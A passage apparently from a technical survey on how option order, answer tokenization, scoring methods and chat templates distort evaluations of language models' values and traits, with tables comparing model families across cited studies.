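| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 92 / 0 / 7 / 1 | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 |

The two Anthropic models favour different slots, as do the two DeepSeek models and the two Meta models. For models with a large excess, the picks partly depend on the options' content, so they don't measure slot preference alone.

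Claude Haiku 4.5 scores below chance because Ovcharov had used it to clean the set. He started with 11,990 items and dropped those that Haiku answered correctly, with the question hidden, in at least five of eight random option orders. The cleaning did not work for GPT-5.6, which still answered more than half of the remaining items correctly. The cleaning also tended to keep items on which Haiku's favourite option was wrong. Ten of the other twelve models in the first round agreed with Haiku's choice on 42–53% of items, against 25% expected by chance, so they shared some of its errors. Filtering items with one model can therefore introduce a bias against models that resemble it.

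A model may be better at guessing the answers to items it helped write. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote new wrong answers for 113 items, its accuracy with the question hidden was 0.381, compared with 0.274 with the original human-written wrong answers. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so this is only a reason for caution about using a model to write items that will compare its own family with other models.

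The format of the options also matters. On LEXam, a set of Swiss law examinations whose options are references such as "i and iii", Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 0.228 with the question hidden. Trait items usually have options that make sense on their own, so an evaluator could run the same check by hiding the dilemma. If a model picks the fair option just as often without the dilemma, its choice depends on the wording of the options and not on the situation described. Counterbalancing does not remove this dependence, because each option keeps its wording when its position changes.

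### From exams and judging to trait items

Stable answers on an exam are poor evidence that a model will give stable answers on a questionnaire about values. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which reports on 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test, shuffling the options changed 0.5–6.2% of frontier models' answers and 25–30% of small models' answers. Neither group systematically favored any position. But a position preference has little effect when a model knows the right answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba on four models in which position bias was detectable only at accuracies of roughly 60–95%. A model that does very well on the law test could still choose by option order on a dilemma with no dominant answer.

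Judging tasks are closer to trait items because they often ask for a choice between similar alternatives, but results from one judging task do not reliably apply even to another. Norman and colleagues found that reversing the option order changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

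*Bits or permutations?* also describes a way to see which part of a bias might carry over from benchmarks to trait items. When every option appears equally often in every position, the spread in how often a model picks each letter equals the flip rate multiplied by the skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order, and the skew is the spread of letter choices among those questions. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate followed accuracy and uncertainty, while the skew followed the model's estimated preference for certain labels. The flip rate is therefore likely to change on trait items. The skew may carry over better, although benchmark results alone cannot establish that.

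Most direct evidence from opinion questions comes from older or smaller models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their order tests on about 3,800 questions from opinion surveys, apparently without varying letters and positions independently, and found similar results. On the census questions, averaging over all orders removed most of the differences between base models and left their answers close to an even split. The averaging itself produces some of that evenness. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale shifted the average survey response of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, in favour of later options.

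Overall results can stay nearly the same while responses to individual items change. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the order from "agree" to "disagree" moved the overall measure only from 0.570 to 0.584. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examines a social bias test in which the model may abstain from choosing between people. Using a single fixed order misstated the abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the items switched between an answer and an abstention when the option order changed.

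The contrast Won and colleagues found between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash remains among the most direct evidence for frontier models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) adds measurements of recent models on questions that require a verdict. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. Listing a verdict first raised its share by 2.1 percentage points on average. In 82.7% of model-item pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 draws.

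The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, whose preference reversed with the wording of the follow-up question. It favored the first-listed option by 15.8 points when asked to restate its view openly, and the last-listed option by up to 23.3 points when asked to answer yes or no. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found a smaller inconsistency when one model compared political statements in both orders. The model favored the second statement by 0.036 on the probability scale in one study and showed almost no preference for either position in another, although order changed about 9% of its choices in both.

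*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treats a model's slot preference as a fixed offset. But for GPT-5-mini, estimating that offset from open restatements and subtracting it from yes-or-no answers would increase the error.

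## Whether an order effect is an artefact or a sign of indifference

When a model changes its answer to an exam question because the options swapped places, at least one of its answers is wrong. But a question about values may have no right answer, and a model with no preference between the options still has to pick one if the evaluator accepts only A or B. Always picking A could be a harmless way to break a tie, or it could be a habit strong enough to override a weak but real preference.

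### The argument and its critics

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have coherent values. They compiled short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, presented each pair in both orders, and pooled the answers into one probability for each pair.

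To these probabilities they fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². It gives the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y as

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula fitted larger models better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

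Critics pointed to pairs on which the order of the options affected the answer more than the outcomes did. They granted that pooling both orders controls for this, but took the effect as a sign that the preferences were weak at best, and at worst outweighed by habits unrelated to values. One defence was that order is another influence on choice, which the variance in the formula already covers, and that this variance falls in larger models.

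Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that some models express indifference through order effects when they have to choose. They acknowledged that even frontier models of the time sometimes gave the same letter in both orders, though less often than small models did. On pairs where OpenAI's GPT-4o had no confident preference, it tended to answer A, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Pooling the two orders turns either tendency into a 50–50 split, which correctly represents indifference.

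They offer two pieces of evidence. First, across many models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices markedly better when the data came from both orders. Second, when GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it answered A in both orders. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000, so its answers did depend on what the options were worth.

### One pair under both readings

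Suppose GPT-4o adds 3 logits to whichever option is labelled A and comes first. It may be exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, or it may prefer the car by 1 logit. The equation from the theory section then predicts the following:

| | Indifferent | Prefers the car by 1 logit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at temperature 0 | A in both orders | A in both orders |
| Chance of answering A at temperature 1, car is A | 95% | 98% |
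| Chance of answering A at temperature 1, money is A | 95% | 88% |
| Car's share of pooled answers at temperature 1 | 50% | 55% |

At temperature 0, an order effect that is an artefact can't be distinguished from one that is a sign of indifference. At temperature 1, with ten replies in each order, the expected difference between the two is one reply out of 20.

Neither piece of evidence in the appendix shows whether the order effect is an artefact or a sign of indifference. An evaluator who used only one order would record a near-certain preference for whichever option came first. Pooling the two orders gives 50% or 55%, which is closer to the truth in both columns, so pooling should improve the fit whether or not the model is indifferent. The changes at $1,000 and $10,000 also fit both readings, because a large enough difference in value will overcome a 3-logit order effect.

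Testing smaller changes in the sum would be more informative. If more money is always better, at most one sum can be exactly as good as the car. So if GPT-4o answers A in both orders at $2,900, $3,000 and $3,100, it can't be exactly indifferent at all three. Either the order of the options is overriding a preference, or the model has no settled ranking of cars against sums in this range. Mazeika and colleagues allow for missing rankings in their account of preferences, but pooling the two orders gives 50% in both cases.

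The defence based on variance also has a drawback. Without the habit, a model that preferred the car by 1 logit would choose it 73% of the time, which the formula converts to a utility gap of 0.62 standard deviations. With the habit, the pooled rate is 55%, which converts to a gap of 0.13. The car still ranks above the money, but the preference looks about a fifth as strong.

### Preferences hidden at temperature 0

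Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, use temperature to separate ties from overridden preferences. They present a pair equally often in both orders and classify the result:

- A preference is robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and picks it more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It is fragile if the model picks the same position in both orders at temperature 0, but favours one option overall at temperature 1.
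- The model is indifferent if it picks the same position at temperature 0 and each option half the time at temperature 1.

The car in the right-hand column of the table is an example of a fragile preference, where the order of the options can lead the model to choose a less preferred option.

Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on two tasks. In one, the model chose the better of two colours for a child's room. In the other, it acted as a hiring manager and chose between two artificial résumés for a mechanical engineer, nurse, journalist or estate agent. The options in each task fell into four tiers of quality, and the researchers picked pairs from the same tier that the model found hard to separate. The model replied with a colour or a candidate's name, so a preference for the letter A could not affect its choice.

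At temperature 0, every model chose colours by position at least 98% of the time in every tier. Yin and colleagues then collected 600 answers per pair, mostly or entirely in new runs at temperature 1. In 8 of the 12 combinations of model and tier, the model chose one colour significantly more often. Llama 3 8B, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time, although at temperature 0 it had chosen whichever colour came second, including burgundy. For résumés, 5 of the 12 pairs showed a significant preference, the largest a 66–34 split.

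Some of these results are weak. After a strict correction for the 12 tests per task, five colour pairs and four résumé pairs remain significant. That is still far more than chance would produce, so in at least some choices that look like tie-breaking, the model leans toward one option. Because the researchers selected near-ties, the figures don't show how common fragile preferences are on an ordinary questionnaire.

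The test can also indicate a preference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. If second place helped hot pink more than it helped burgundy, hot pink could win overall without any preference for the colour itself. And if the position effect is very strong, a preference won't show even at temperature 1. In the main résumé run, GPT-4o-mini chose the first candidate in all 192 comparisons of top-tier résumés, which hides any preference it may have had. A finding of indifference is therefore least reliable for the models with the strongest order effects.

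### The favoured position depends on quality

Mazeika and colleagues found that each model tended to favour the same position across its low-confidence pairs, as one would expect if it used that position to express "no preference". Yin and colleagues found that the favoured position changed with the quality of the options. The table gives the percentage of choices for the first option at temperature 1. It includes the larger Claude 4 Sonnet, which they tested only on colours.

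| Task | Model | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Colours | Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Colours | Llama 3 8B | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Colours | Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Résumés | GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Résumés | Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Résumés | Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |

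All the models favoured the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, but they switched at different levels of quality. When both résumés were from the second tier, Llama 3 8B usually chose the first and the other two models usually chose the second. The models did not always see the same colours or résumés, so part of this difference may come from the items.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard, so the order effect depends on whether the options fall above or below it. They add that this doesn't explain why some models favour the middle of three options. Whatever the cause, a model whose favoured position depends on the options' quality must have registered something about them. It may still be indifferent between two poor résumés, but it doesn't ignore their content when it breaks the tie.

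This matters for value questionnaires, which often mix choices between two goods with choices between two harms. If the pattern holds there, the same model family could favour the first option on some items and the second on others, so a single correction for the whole family would not work for both.

### Portfolios close in utility

Buchanan and Foster can measure how close two options are, because their portfolios differ only in expected return and risk. They assume that a model values a portfolio with expected return r and standard deviation s, both in percent, at

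V = r − β(s² + r²),

where a positive β means that the model dislikes risk. The log-odds of choosing option A over option B are then

α + κ(V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>),

where α is the advantage of being first and labelled A, and κ is how sharply the model responds to differences in value. For the open models, Buchanan and Foster remove α by averaging the log-odds over both layouts, and estimate β and κ from what remains.

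Every model was risk-averse. For the seven open models, this simple formula explained 89–98% of the variation in the corrected log-odds on pairs chosen to be informative, and 48–71% on randomly drawn pairs. A model can therefore have both a fairly orderly set of preferences and a habit of favouring one position, as Mazeika and colleagues claim.

As reported in the theory section, position decided more choices when the portfolios were closer in value. Buchanan and Foster write that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are identical. Their own figure of 14% for choices that traded return against risk contradicts this.

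The portfolios of equal estimated utility were not exact ties either. After correction for position, the models' scores still favoured one portfolio over the other by 1.8 logits on average, compared with 4.2 on the trade-offs and 6.1 where one portfolio was plainly better. Exact indifference would be a score of zero, which measured log-odds will almost never equal. The results look more like a threshold, where position decides the choice whenever its effect is larger than the difference in value. It is defensible to call everything below the threshold "indifference", but the word then covers weak preferences as well as ties.

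The models also differed in how much the effect of position grew as the options became closer. Position decided 18% of Gemma 2 9B's trade-offs and 27% of its choices between equal portfolios, compared with 15% and 59% for Llama 3.1 70B. Which model was more affected therefore depended on the type of item.

### What this means for comparing families

Suppose GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both indifferent on a dilemma between fairness and aggregate benefit, and both follow the habits that Mazeika and colleagues describe. If the fair option is A, GPT-4o picks fairness and Claude picks aggregate benefit. Their trait levels are equal, so the difference in their answers is item bias. Showing that each habit expresses indifference would explain this bias but not remove it, whereas pooling answers from both orders removes it in this case.

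Pooling works less well when models have weak preferences. One of Buchanan and Foster's sample questions offers a choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and one with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation. Their estimates imply that Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both prefer the second portfolio. But Gemma's preference is 7.6 logits and Llama's is only 0.12, which is less than the 0.17 by which Llama favours option A on average. At temperature 0, Gemma should pick the second portfolio in either order, while Llama should answer A in both. At temperature 1, Gemma should pick the second portfolio in over 99% of answers pooled across both orders, and Llama in about 53%.

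The two models rank the portfolios the same way, so enough pooled replies could still show correctly which outcome each model prefers. But comparing how often they choose the riskier portfolio would show a large difference, most of it due to how sharply each model responds to value. The pair is nearly tied for Llama but not at all for Gemma, so an evaluator can't find the vulnerable items by looking for near-ties in the average across models and has to check each item in each family.

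A more direct test of the indifference argument would be to offer "no preference" as a third answer and check whether models choose it on the pairs where they now always answer A. But the extra answer could change how models choose between the original two. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other shifted to some degree in all twelve models.

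## Experiments that change only how the answer is split into tokens

A model can answer two prompts differently even when they contain the same characters, because the characters may be split into different tokens. The split depends on both the developer, who builds the tokenizer, and the evaluator, who decides where the prompt ends and which token counts as the answer.

### How tokenizers differ

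A tokenizer learns its vocabulary from a body of text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Most tokenizers also apply fixed rules before merging, and these rules vary. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, while some others cut them into single digits. The number 10 is therefore one token in some model families and two in others.

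The main complication for choice items is that many tokenizers attach a space to whatever follows it. In Llama 3.1, "D" is vocabulary entry 35 at the start of a line and entry 423 after a space.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reports their scores on an English analogy test, where guessing would score 0.25. Twelve models scored between 0.75 and 0.82, and the other two scored 0.70 and 0.36. The choice of tokenizer can therefore change a model's answers considerably. But it affected how all the training text was split, and also how much text each model was trained on, because every model had the same budget of tokens. That budget covered about 100 gigabytes of text with one tokenizer and 471 with another. Other experiments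 keep the trained model fixed and change only the tokens around its answer.

### Reading the wrong token

Suppose a prompt ends with "Answer:". A space usually follows a colon, so the model puts most of its probability on tokens that begin with a space. It might give 0.60 to A with a space, 0.35 to B with a space, 0.01 to A without one and 0.02 to B without one. An evaluator who compares only the letters without spaces, which hold 3% of the probability, will record B, although the model would write A more often.

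An evaluator can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of every variant of each answer, as *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) does for "yes" and "no". In the example, A then wins by 0.61 to 0.37. The evaluator can also look up the probabilities of the letters with a leading space, or move the space into the prompt and look up the letters without it. The last two methods look equivalent because the full text is "Answer: A" in both.

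### One space in fifteen models

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two ways of splitting the answer into tokens. One ends the prompt with a space and compares the probabilities of the bare letters. The other ends the prompt with a colon and compares the probabilities of the letters with a space in front. The argument for the bare letters is that they are the same tokens that name the options in the prompt, where each letter starts a line. The argument for the letters with a space is that the tokenizer would normally produce them for the full text, so they are the form that appeared most in training. Published evaluations are split between the two methods, and one widely used software framework is inconsistent from one dataset to the next.

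Fifteen open models answered the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam benchmark without being shown worked examples. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy (%), space in prompt | Change in accuracy when the space goes with the letter | Calibration error, space in prompt | Change in calibration error when the space goes with the letter |
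|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.25 | +1.63 | 2.16 | −1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | +2.46 | 2.58 | −2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.28 | +1.45 | 4.19 | −0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.16 | +0.48 | 1.47 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | +0.29 | 3.91 | +0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | +1.70 | 7.40 | −5.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43 | +0.34 | 20.34 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.17 | +0.14 | 2.18 | −1.27 |
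| Mistral 7B | 60.17 | +0.11 | 1.40 | −0.89 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 59.70 | +0.35 | 12.83 | −0.85 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77.28 | +0.38 | 0.79 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.38 | +1.61 | 2.88 | +0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | +1.31 | 1.10 | −0.38 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | +1.80 | 2.95 | −1.00 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 23.65 | +0.74 | 12.00 | −7.95 |

Every model was more accurate when the space was tokenized with the answer letter than when it was left in the prompt, though the gain was not significant for Gemma 3 12B or Mistral 7B. Calibration error fell in 12 models, significantly in 10 of them. The change also moved Qwen 2.5 72B into first place, from 0.4 points behind Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to 0.6 points ahead.

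The effect differs between some model families. The three Qwen models gained 1.3 to 1.8 points and the three Mistral models 0.1 to 0.4, so putting the space in the prompt lowers Qwen's scores more than Mistral's. The Llama models' gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.5 points, so they don't show a common family effect.

The gain also differs between sets of questions. The largest in the study was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text reports this gain on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, but its full table shows it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. There, the model's score rose from 63.3% to 75.0%, while Mistral 7B gained 0.4 points and Mistral Small 0.9.

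In further tests, Llama 3.1 8B still gained 1.9 points with five worked examples in the prompt. When it reasoned before answering, the gain fell to 0.5 points and was no longer significant. The gain disappeared when digits replaced the letters, because its tokenizer makes the space and the digit separate tokens in both conditions.

*Mind the Gap* also concludes that the space matters more than the order of the options. Across the original order and five random shuffles, accuracy varied by about one point, while moving the space changed it by 1.5 to 2.5 points in each order. But a random shuffle spreads the correct answers over all four letters, so a model's preference for one label largely cancels out. When Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to A, Llama-30B's accuracy rose by 15 points, which is a fairer measure of how much order and labels can affect accuracy.

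### When an answer takes several tokens

With lettered options, the answer is usually one token. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes two other formats, one with no option list and one with an unlabelled list, in which the evaluator scores the full text of each option. To do this, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the option's tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it, or equivalently adds their logarithms.

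Each further token multiplies an answer's score by a number below 1, so short answers have an advantage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B chose short topic names such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often when it classified questions this way. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which in its simplest form divides the summed log probabilities by the number of tokens. This overcorrected, and the model chose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is nearly certain after "Business &" and so raises the label's average. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar result for grammar. After the early stages of training, singular verbs of two tokens always had a higher average than plural verbs of one token.

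Dividing by the number of tokens also makes the score depend on the tokenizer. Suppose two models each give "Agree" a probability of 0.30 and "Disagree" 0.20, with the rest on other words. For the first model, both words are single tokens. The second splits "Disagree" into "Dis", with probability 0.25, and "agree", with probability 0.80 after "Dis", which multiply to the same 0.20. The table shows the share of the two answers' combined score that goes to "Agree".

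| Scoring method | "Disagree" is one token | "Disagree" is two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | 60% | 60% |
| Average per token | 60% | 40% |
| Average per character | 49% | 49% |
| First token only | 60% | 55% |

Averaging per token reverses the second model's answer, although the two models agree completely. The plain sum treats them alike. Splitting a word does not in itself lower its probability, although evaluators often describe summing as a penalty on longer splits. The token "Dis" has a probability above 0.20 because it also begins words such as "Disappointing", and the second token only removes that excess. Summing penalises the second model only if that model gives the whole word a lower probability. In both families, summing still puts longer text at a disadvantage, such as "Strongly disagree" against "Agree".

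Averaging per character or per byte doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and *Beyond Metrics* (2024) prefers it for that reason. In the example, it treats the two models alike but shifts both towards "Disagree", the longer word. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) defines another method, which subtracts the log-probability that the answer would have without the question. This corrects for words that have a high probability in any context, but on an attitude questionnaire it may also remove a real tendency to agree.

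No method is best everywhere. *Evalita-LLM* (2025) found that averaging per byte gave most models lower scores than the plain sum on prompts whose answers combined a letter with the option's text. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, compared the methods on 15 models and counted how often each gave the best result on each task. An evaluator of values can't choose a method this way, because trait items have no correct answers.

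### The LLaMA discrepancy of 2023

In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 0.488 on MMLU on Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard, although Meta had published a score of about 0.64. In response, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running the benchmark. The original MMLU code compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. Stanford's HELM has the model write a letter. EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which the leaderboard used, at the time summed the log-probabilities of the letter and the full text of each option.

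LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 and 0.637 with the first two programs but fell below Falcon-40B with the harness. Falcon-40B's score dropped much less, from 0.558 and 0.571 to 0.527. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, rose from about 0.26 to 0.333.

In the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one of the users who raised the problem traced the low scores to another cause, the way the harness encoded the prompt and the answer. A later version of the harness had fixed this, and the user said the fix raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average and LLaMA-65B's score to 63.7. The user found it odd that the problem affected only LLaMA models. In general, tokenizing the prompt and the answer separately can, depending on the tokenizer, produce different tokens where they meet than tokenizing them together. Hugging Face later updated the leaderboard with corrected results.

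Nobody in these accounts changed only the encoding and reported the result for each model. The three programs also differed in prompt wording and scoring method, so it is unclear how much of LLaMA-65B's 15-point loss came from tokenization. Still, the case shows that a single program applied identically to every model can put one model family at a disadvantage.

### Letters, digits and brackets

In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) used 48 formats to ask seven models questions about images. They combined four sets of labels (capitals, lower-case letters, digits and Roman numerals) with different punctuation, and rotated the options to control for order.

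In some formats the tokenizer fuses a label with its punctuation. "(A)" may become "(A" and ")", so the token for A alone never appears in the prompt. Rosenthal and colleagues compared formats with and without such fusion:

| Tokenizer type | Model | Average change in accuracy with fused labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | LLaVA-1.5 | −43.4 |
| Llama | Phi-3.5 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2 | LLaVA-OV | −30.6 |
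| Qwen2 | Qwen2-VL | −18.3 |
| Qwen2 | Qwen2.5-VL | +0.9 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-4 | +4.2 |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 | labels never fused |

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the losses to fusion and recommend checking that labels remain separate tokens. But results for three models with the same type of tokenizer range from a large loss to a slight gain, so the model's training must matter too.

In their detailed results for MMBench, one of the five question sets, LLaVA-OV got 85% of questions right with labels such as "(A)" and 9% with labels such as "(a)" when commas separated the options. Its tokenizer turns both kinds of three-character label into two tokens, so it must merge two of the characters in each. Coverage, which appears to be the share of replies that named a valid option, was 100% for the capitals and 11% for the lower-case letters, so most of the loss came from invalid responses rather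 than wrong choices. This may be because the researchers allowed only as many output tokens as the bare label needs, which would cut short any reply that opens with a bracket.

Labels can also matter when they are single tokens. With dots after the labels and line breaks between options, LLaVA-OV's score on MMBench fell from 85.5% with capital letters to 65.1% with Roman numerals, while Gemma 3's went from 77.7% to 77.9%. Each numeral is one token for both models. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL did about as well with the names of Greek letters as with ordinary letters, and better than with digits, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the differences either.

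On a test of fine visual detail, the scores of two newer models, GPT-5.2 nano and GPT-5.2 mini, varied by about four points across the 48 formats. Rosenthal and colleagues didn't trace this variation to tokenization.

### From knowledge questions to trait items

Apart from some classification tasks, these experiments used questions with right answers. They show that the tokens around an answer can affect accuracy, and that the effect varies by model. They leave open whether a different token would make a model look fairer or more cautious, because accuracy doesn't show which options the model switched between. The theory section suggests that trait items would be more susceptible, since models often give their options nearly equal probabilities.

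The risk also depends on the answer format. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) asks for ratings from 1 to 5 and reads the probabilities of those five tokens in models from the DeepSeek, GPT, Llama and Qwen families. This avoids normalising for length, but tokenizers differ in how they handle digits. Rosenthal and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5 need two tokens to write a digit. If the first token is only a space, an evaluator who reads only that token's probabilities will miss the rating.

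A scale from 1 to 10 is riskier because, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) warns, tokenizers split such numbers differently. If a model family's tokenizer splits 10 into "1" and "0", an evaluator who reads only the first token will count every 10 as a 1, so a model that strongly agrees would appear to strongly disagree. A model whose tokenizer has a single token for 10 would be scored correctly.

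Common English rating words seem less likely to cause differences between models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense counted the tokens in the labels of eight datasets for Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-J. Labels on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive" averaged 1.40 tokens in all four, as expected if each word is one token. The families differed more on specialised labels, such as the names of banking requests, which averaged 3.51 tokens in Llama 3.1 and 3.75 in GPT-J. Reading only the first token would still not distinguish "very negative" from "very positive" in any of the four families, because both labels begin with the same token.

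A scoring method can affect model families differently even when they split the answers identically. On that sentiment scale, dividing by the number of tokens lowered Mistral 7B's score from 40.7 to 33.4 and raised Qwen 2.5's from 35.8 to 42.5. These are F1 scores, which measure accuracy and here weight every label equally. Results varied widely with the choice of worked examples, so the size of this contrast is uncertain.

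When two families split an answer word differently, averaging per token creates an item bias that varies with the model's opinion. In the "Agree" and "Disagree" example, it moves the second model's log-odds towards "Disagree" by half the absolute value of that word's log-probability. The shift is 0.80 logits when the probability is 0.20, and 1.96 logits when it is 0.02, so the error is largest on the statements the model is least likely to reject. Reversing the order of the two answers doesn't help, because "Disagree" is split the same way in either position. On reverse-keyed items, the error pushes the trait score the other way, but the errors cancel only if "Disagree" is equally probable on both kinds of item.

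## Experiments that switch the chat template on and off

A chat template wraps an item in markers, sets the point from which the model continues, and can add instructions that the evaluator didn't write. All three can differ between model families.

### What a template adds

Suppose the item is "Which matters more to you? A. Fairness. B. Total benefit. Reply with one letter." The evaluator sends it as a single user message without a system prompt. The standard templates of two open models then build these prompts:

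| Part of the prompt | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct, early versions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the item | An opening marker, the role name "system", the text "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." and a closing marker | A token that marks the start of the text |
| Around the item | An opening marker, the role name "user", the item and a closing marker | An opening instruction tag, the item and a closing instruction tag |
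| Start of the reply | An opening marker, the role name "assistant" and a line break | Nothing more, so the reply follows the closing tag |

The sentence about Qwen is a default system prompt, which the template inserts when the evaluator supplies none. The Qwen prompt therefore gives the model's name, maker and role before the question about what matters to "you", while the Mistral prompt contains only the question. The reply also starts after a line break in the Qwen prompt and after a tag in the Mistral prompt, so the token for the letter A may differ.

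Some evaluators use the same system prompt for every model. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) places the same instruction inside the templates of 19 chat-trained models, and *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) uses "You are a helpful assistant" as its standard condition for value-survey questions. A shared prompt replaces default system prompts such as Qwen's, but the template markers still differ between models, and some prompts have no system message. For example, *Necessary for What?* (2026), which asks models to answer surveys as particular people, sends Mistral 7B everything in one user message.

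Small changes to a system prompt may matter little if the instruction stays the same. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tried several versions of an instruction to be a consistent respondent, and the model's agreement with people's real answers hardly changed. With an instruction to be inconsistent, agreement fell below chance. But Qwen's default system prompt and an empty one are not two versions of the same instruction, and even a generic system prompt shifted Claude Opus 4.8's answers in the experiment by Won and colleagues.

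### Why neither format treats families alike

If the evaluator drops all the templates, every model gets the same characters, but the models are not equally prepared for them. Chat training teaches a model to answer inside its template, and how well that carries over to plain text depends on how the developer trained it.

*The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Dragon LLM, includes an extreme example from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Qwen3 32B scored 0.37 on the raw text and 0.88 when the researchers reformatted the tasks as a conversation. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.66 to 0.78. Llama led by 29 points on the raw text and Qwen led by 10 in the conversation format, so anyone who compared them on raw text would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for chat users. Caillaut and colleagues generally saw only small differences between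 the formats, and their reformatting may have changed more than the chat template's markers.

On other tasks, the template lowers performance. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), which tested 200 mathematics questions per model, adding the template without changing the prompt's content lowered accuracy in all six models. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a set of French and English models, notes that some chat-trained models do better without a template on certain tasks. It reports the higher of the two scores for each model and task to avoid penalising a model for its formatting. This rule can't be applied to a value questionnaire, because if a model picks fairness in one format and total benefit in the other, neither answer counts as a higher score.

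### Base and chat-trained models in matched formats

Choosing a format is hardest when an evaluator compares a base model with its chat-trained version, because the base model was never trained on the template. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) uses the template where a model has one and plain text otherwise. It also gives base models a statement to complete and chat-trained models a direct question, so training, format and wording all change together.

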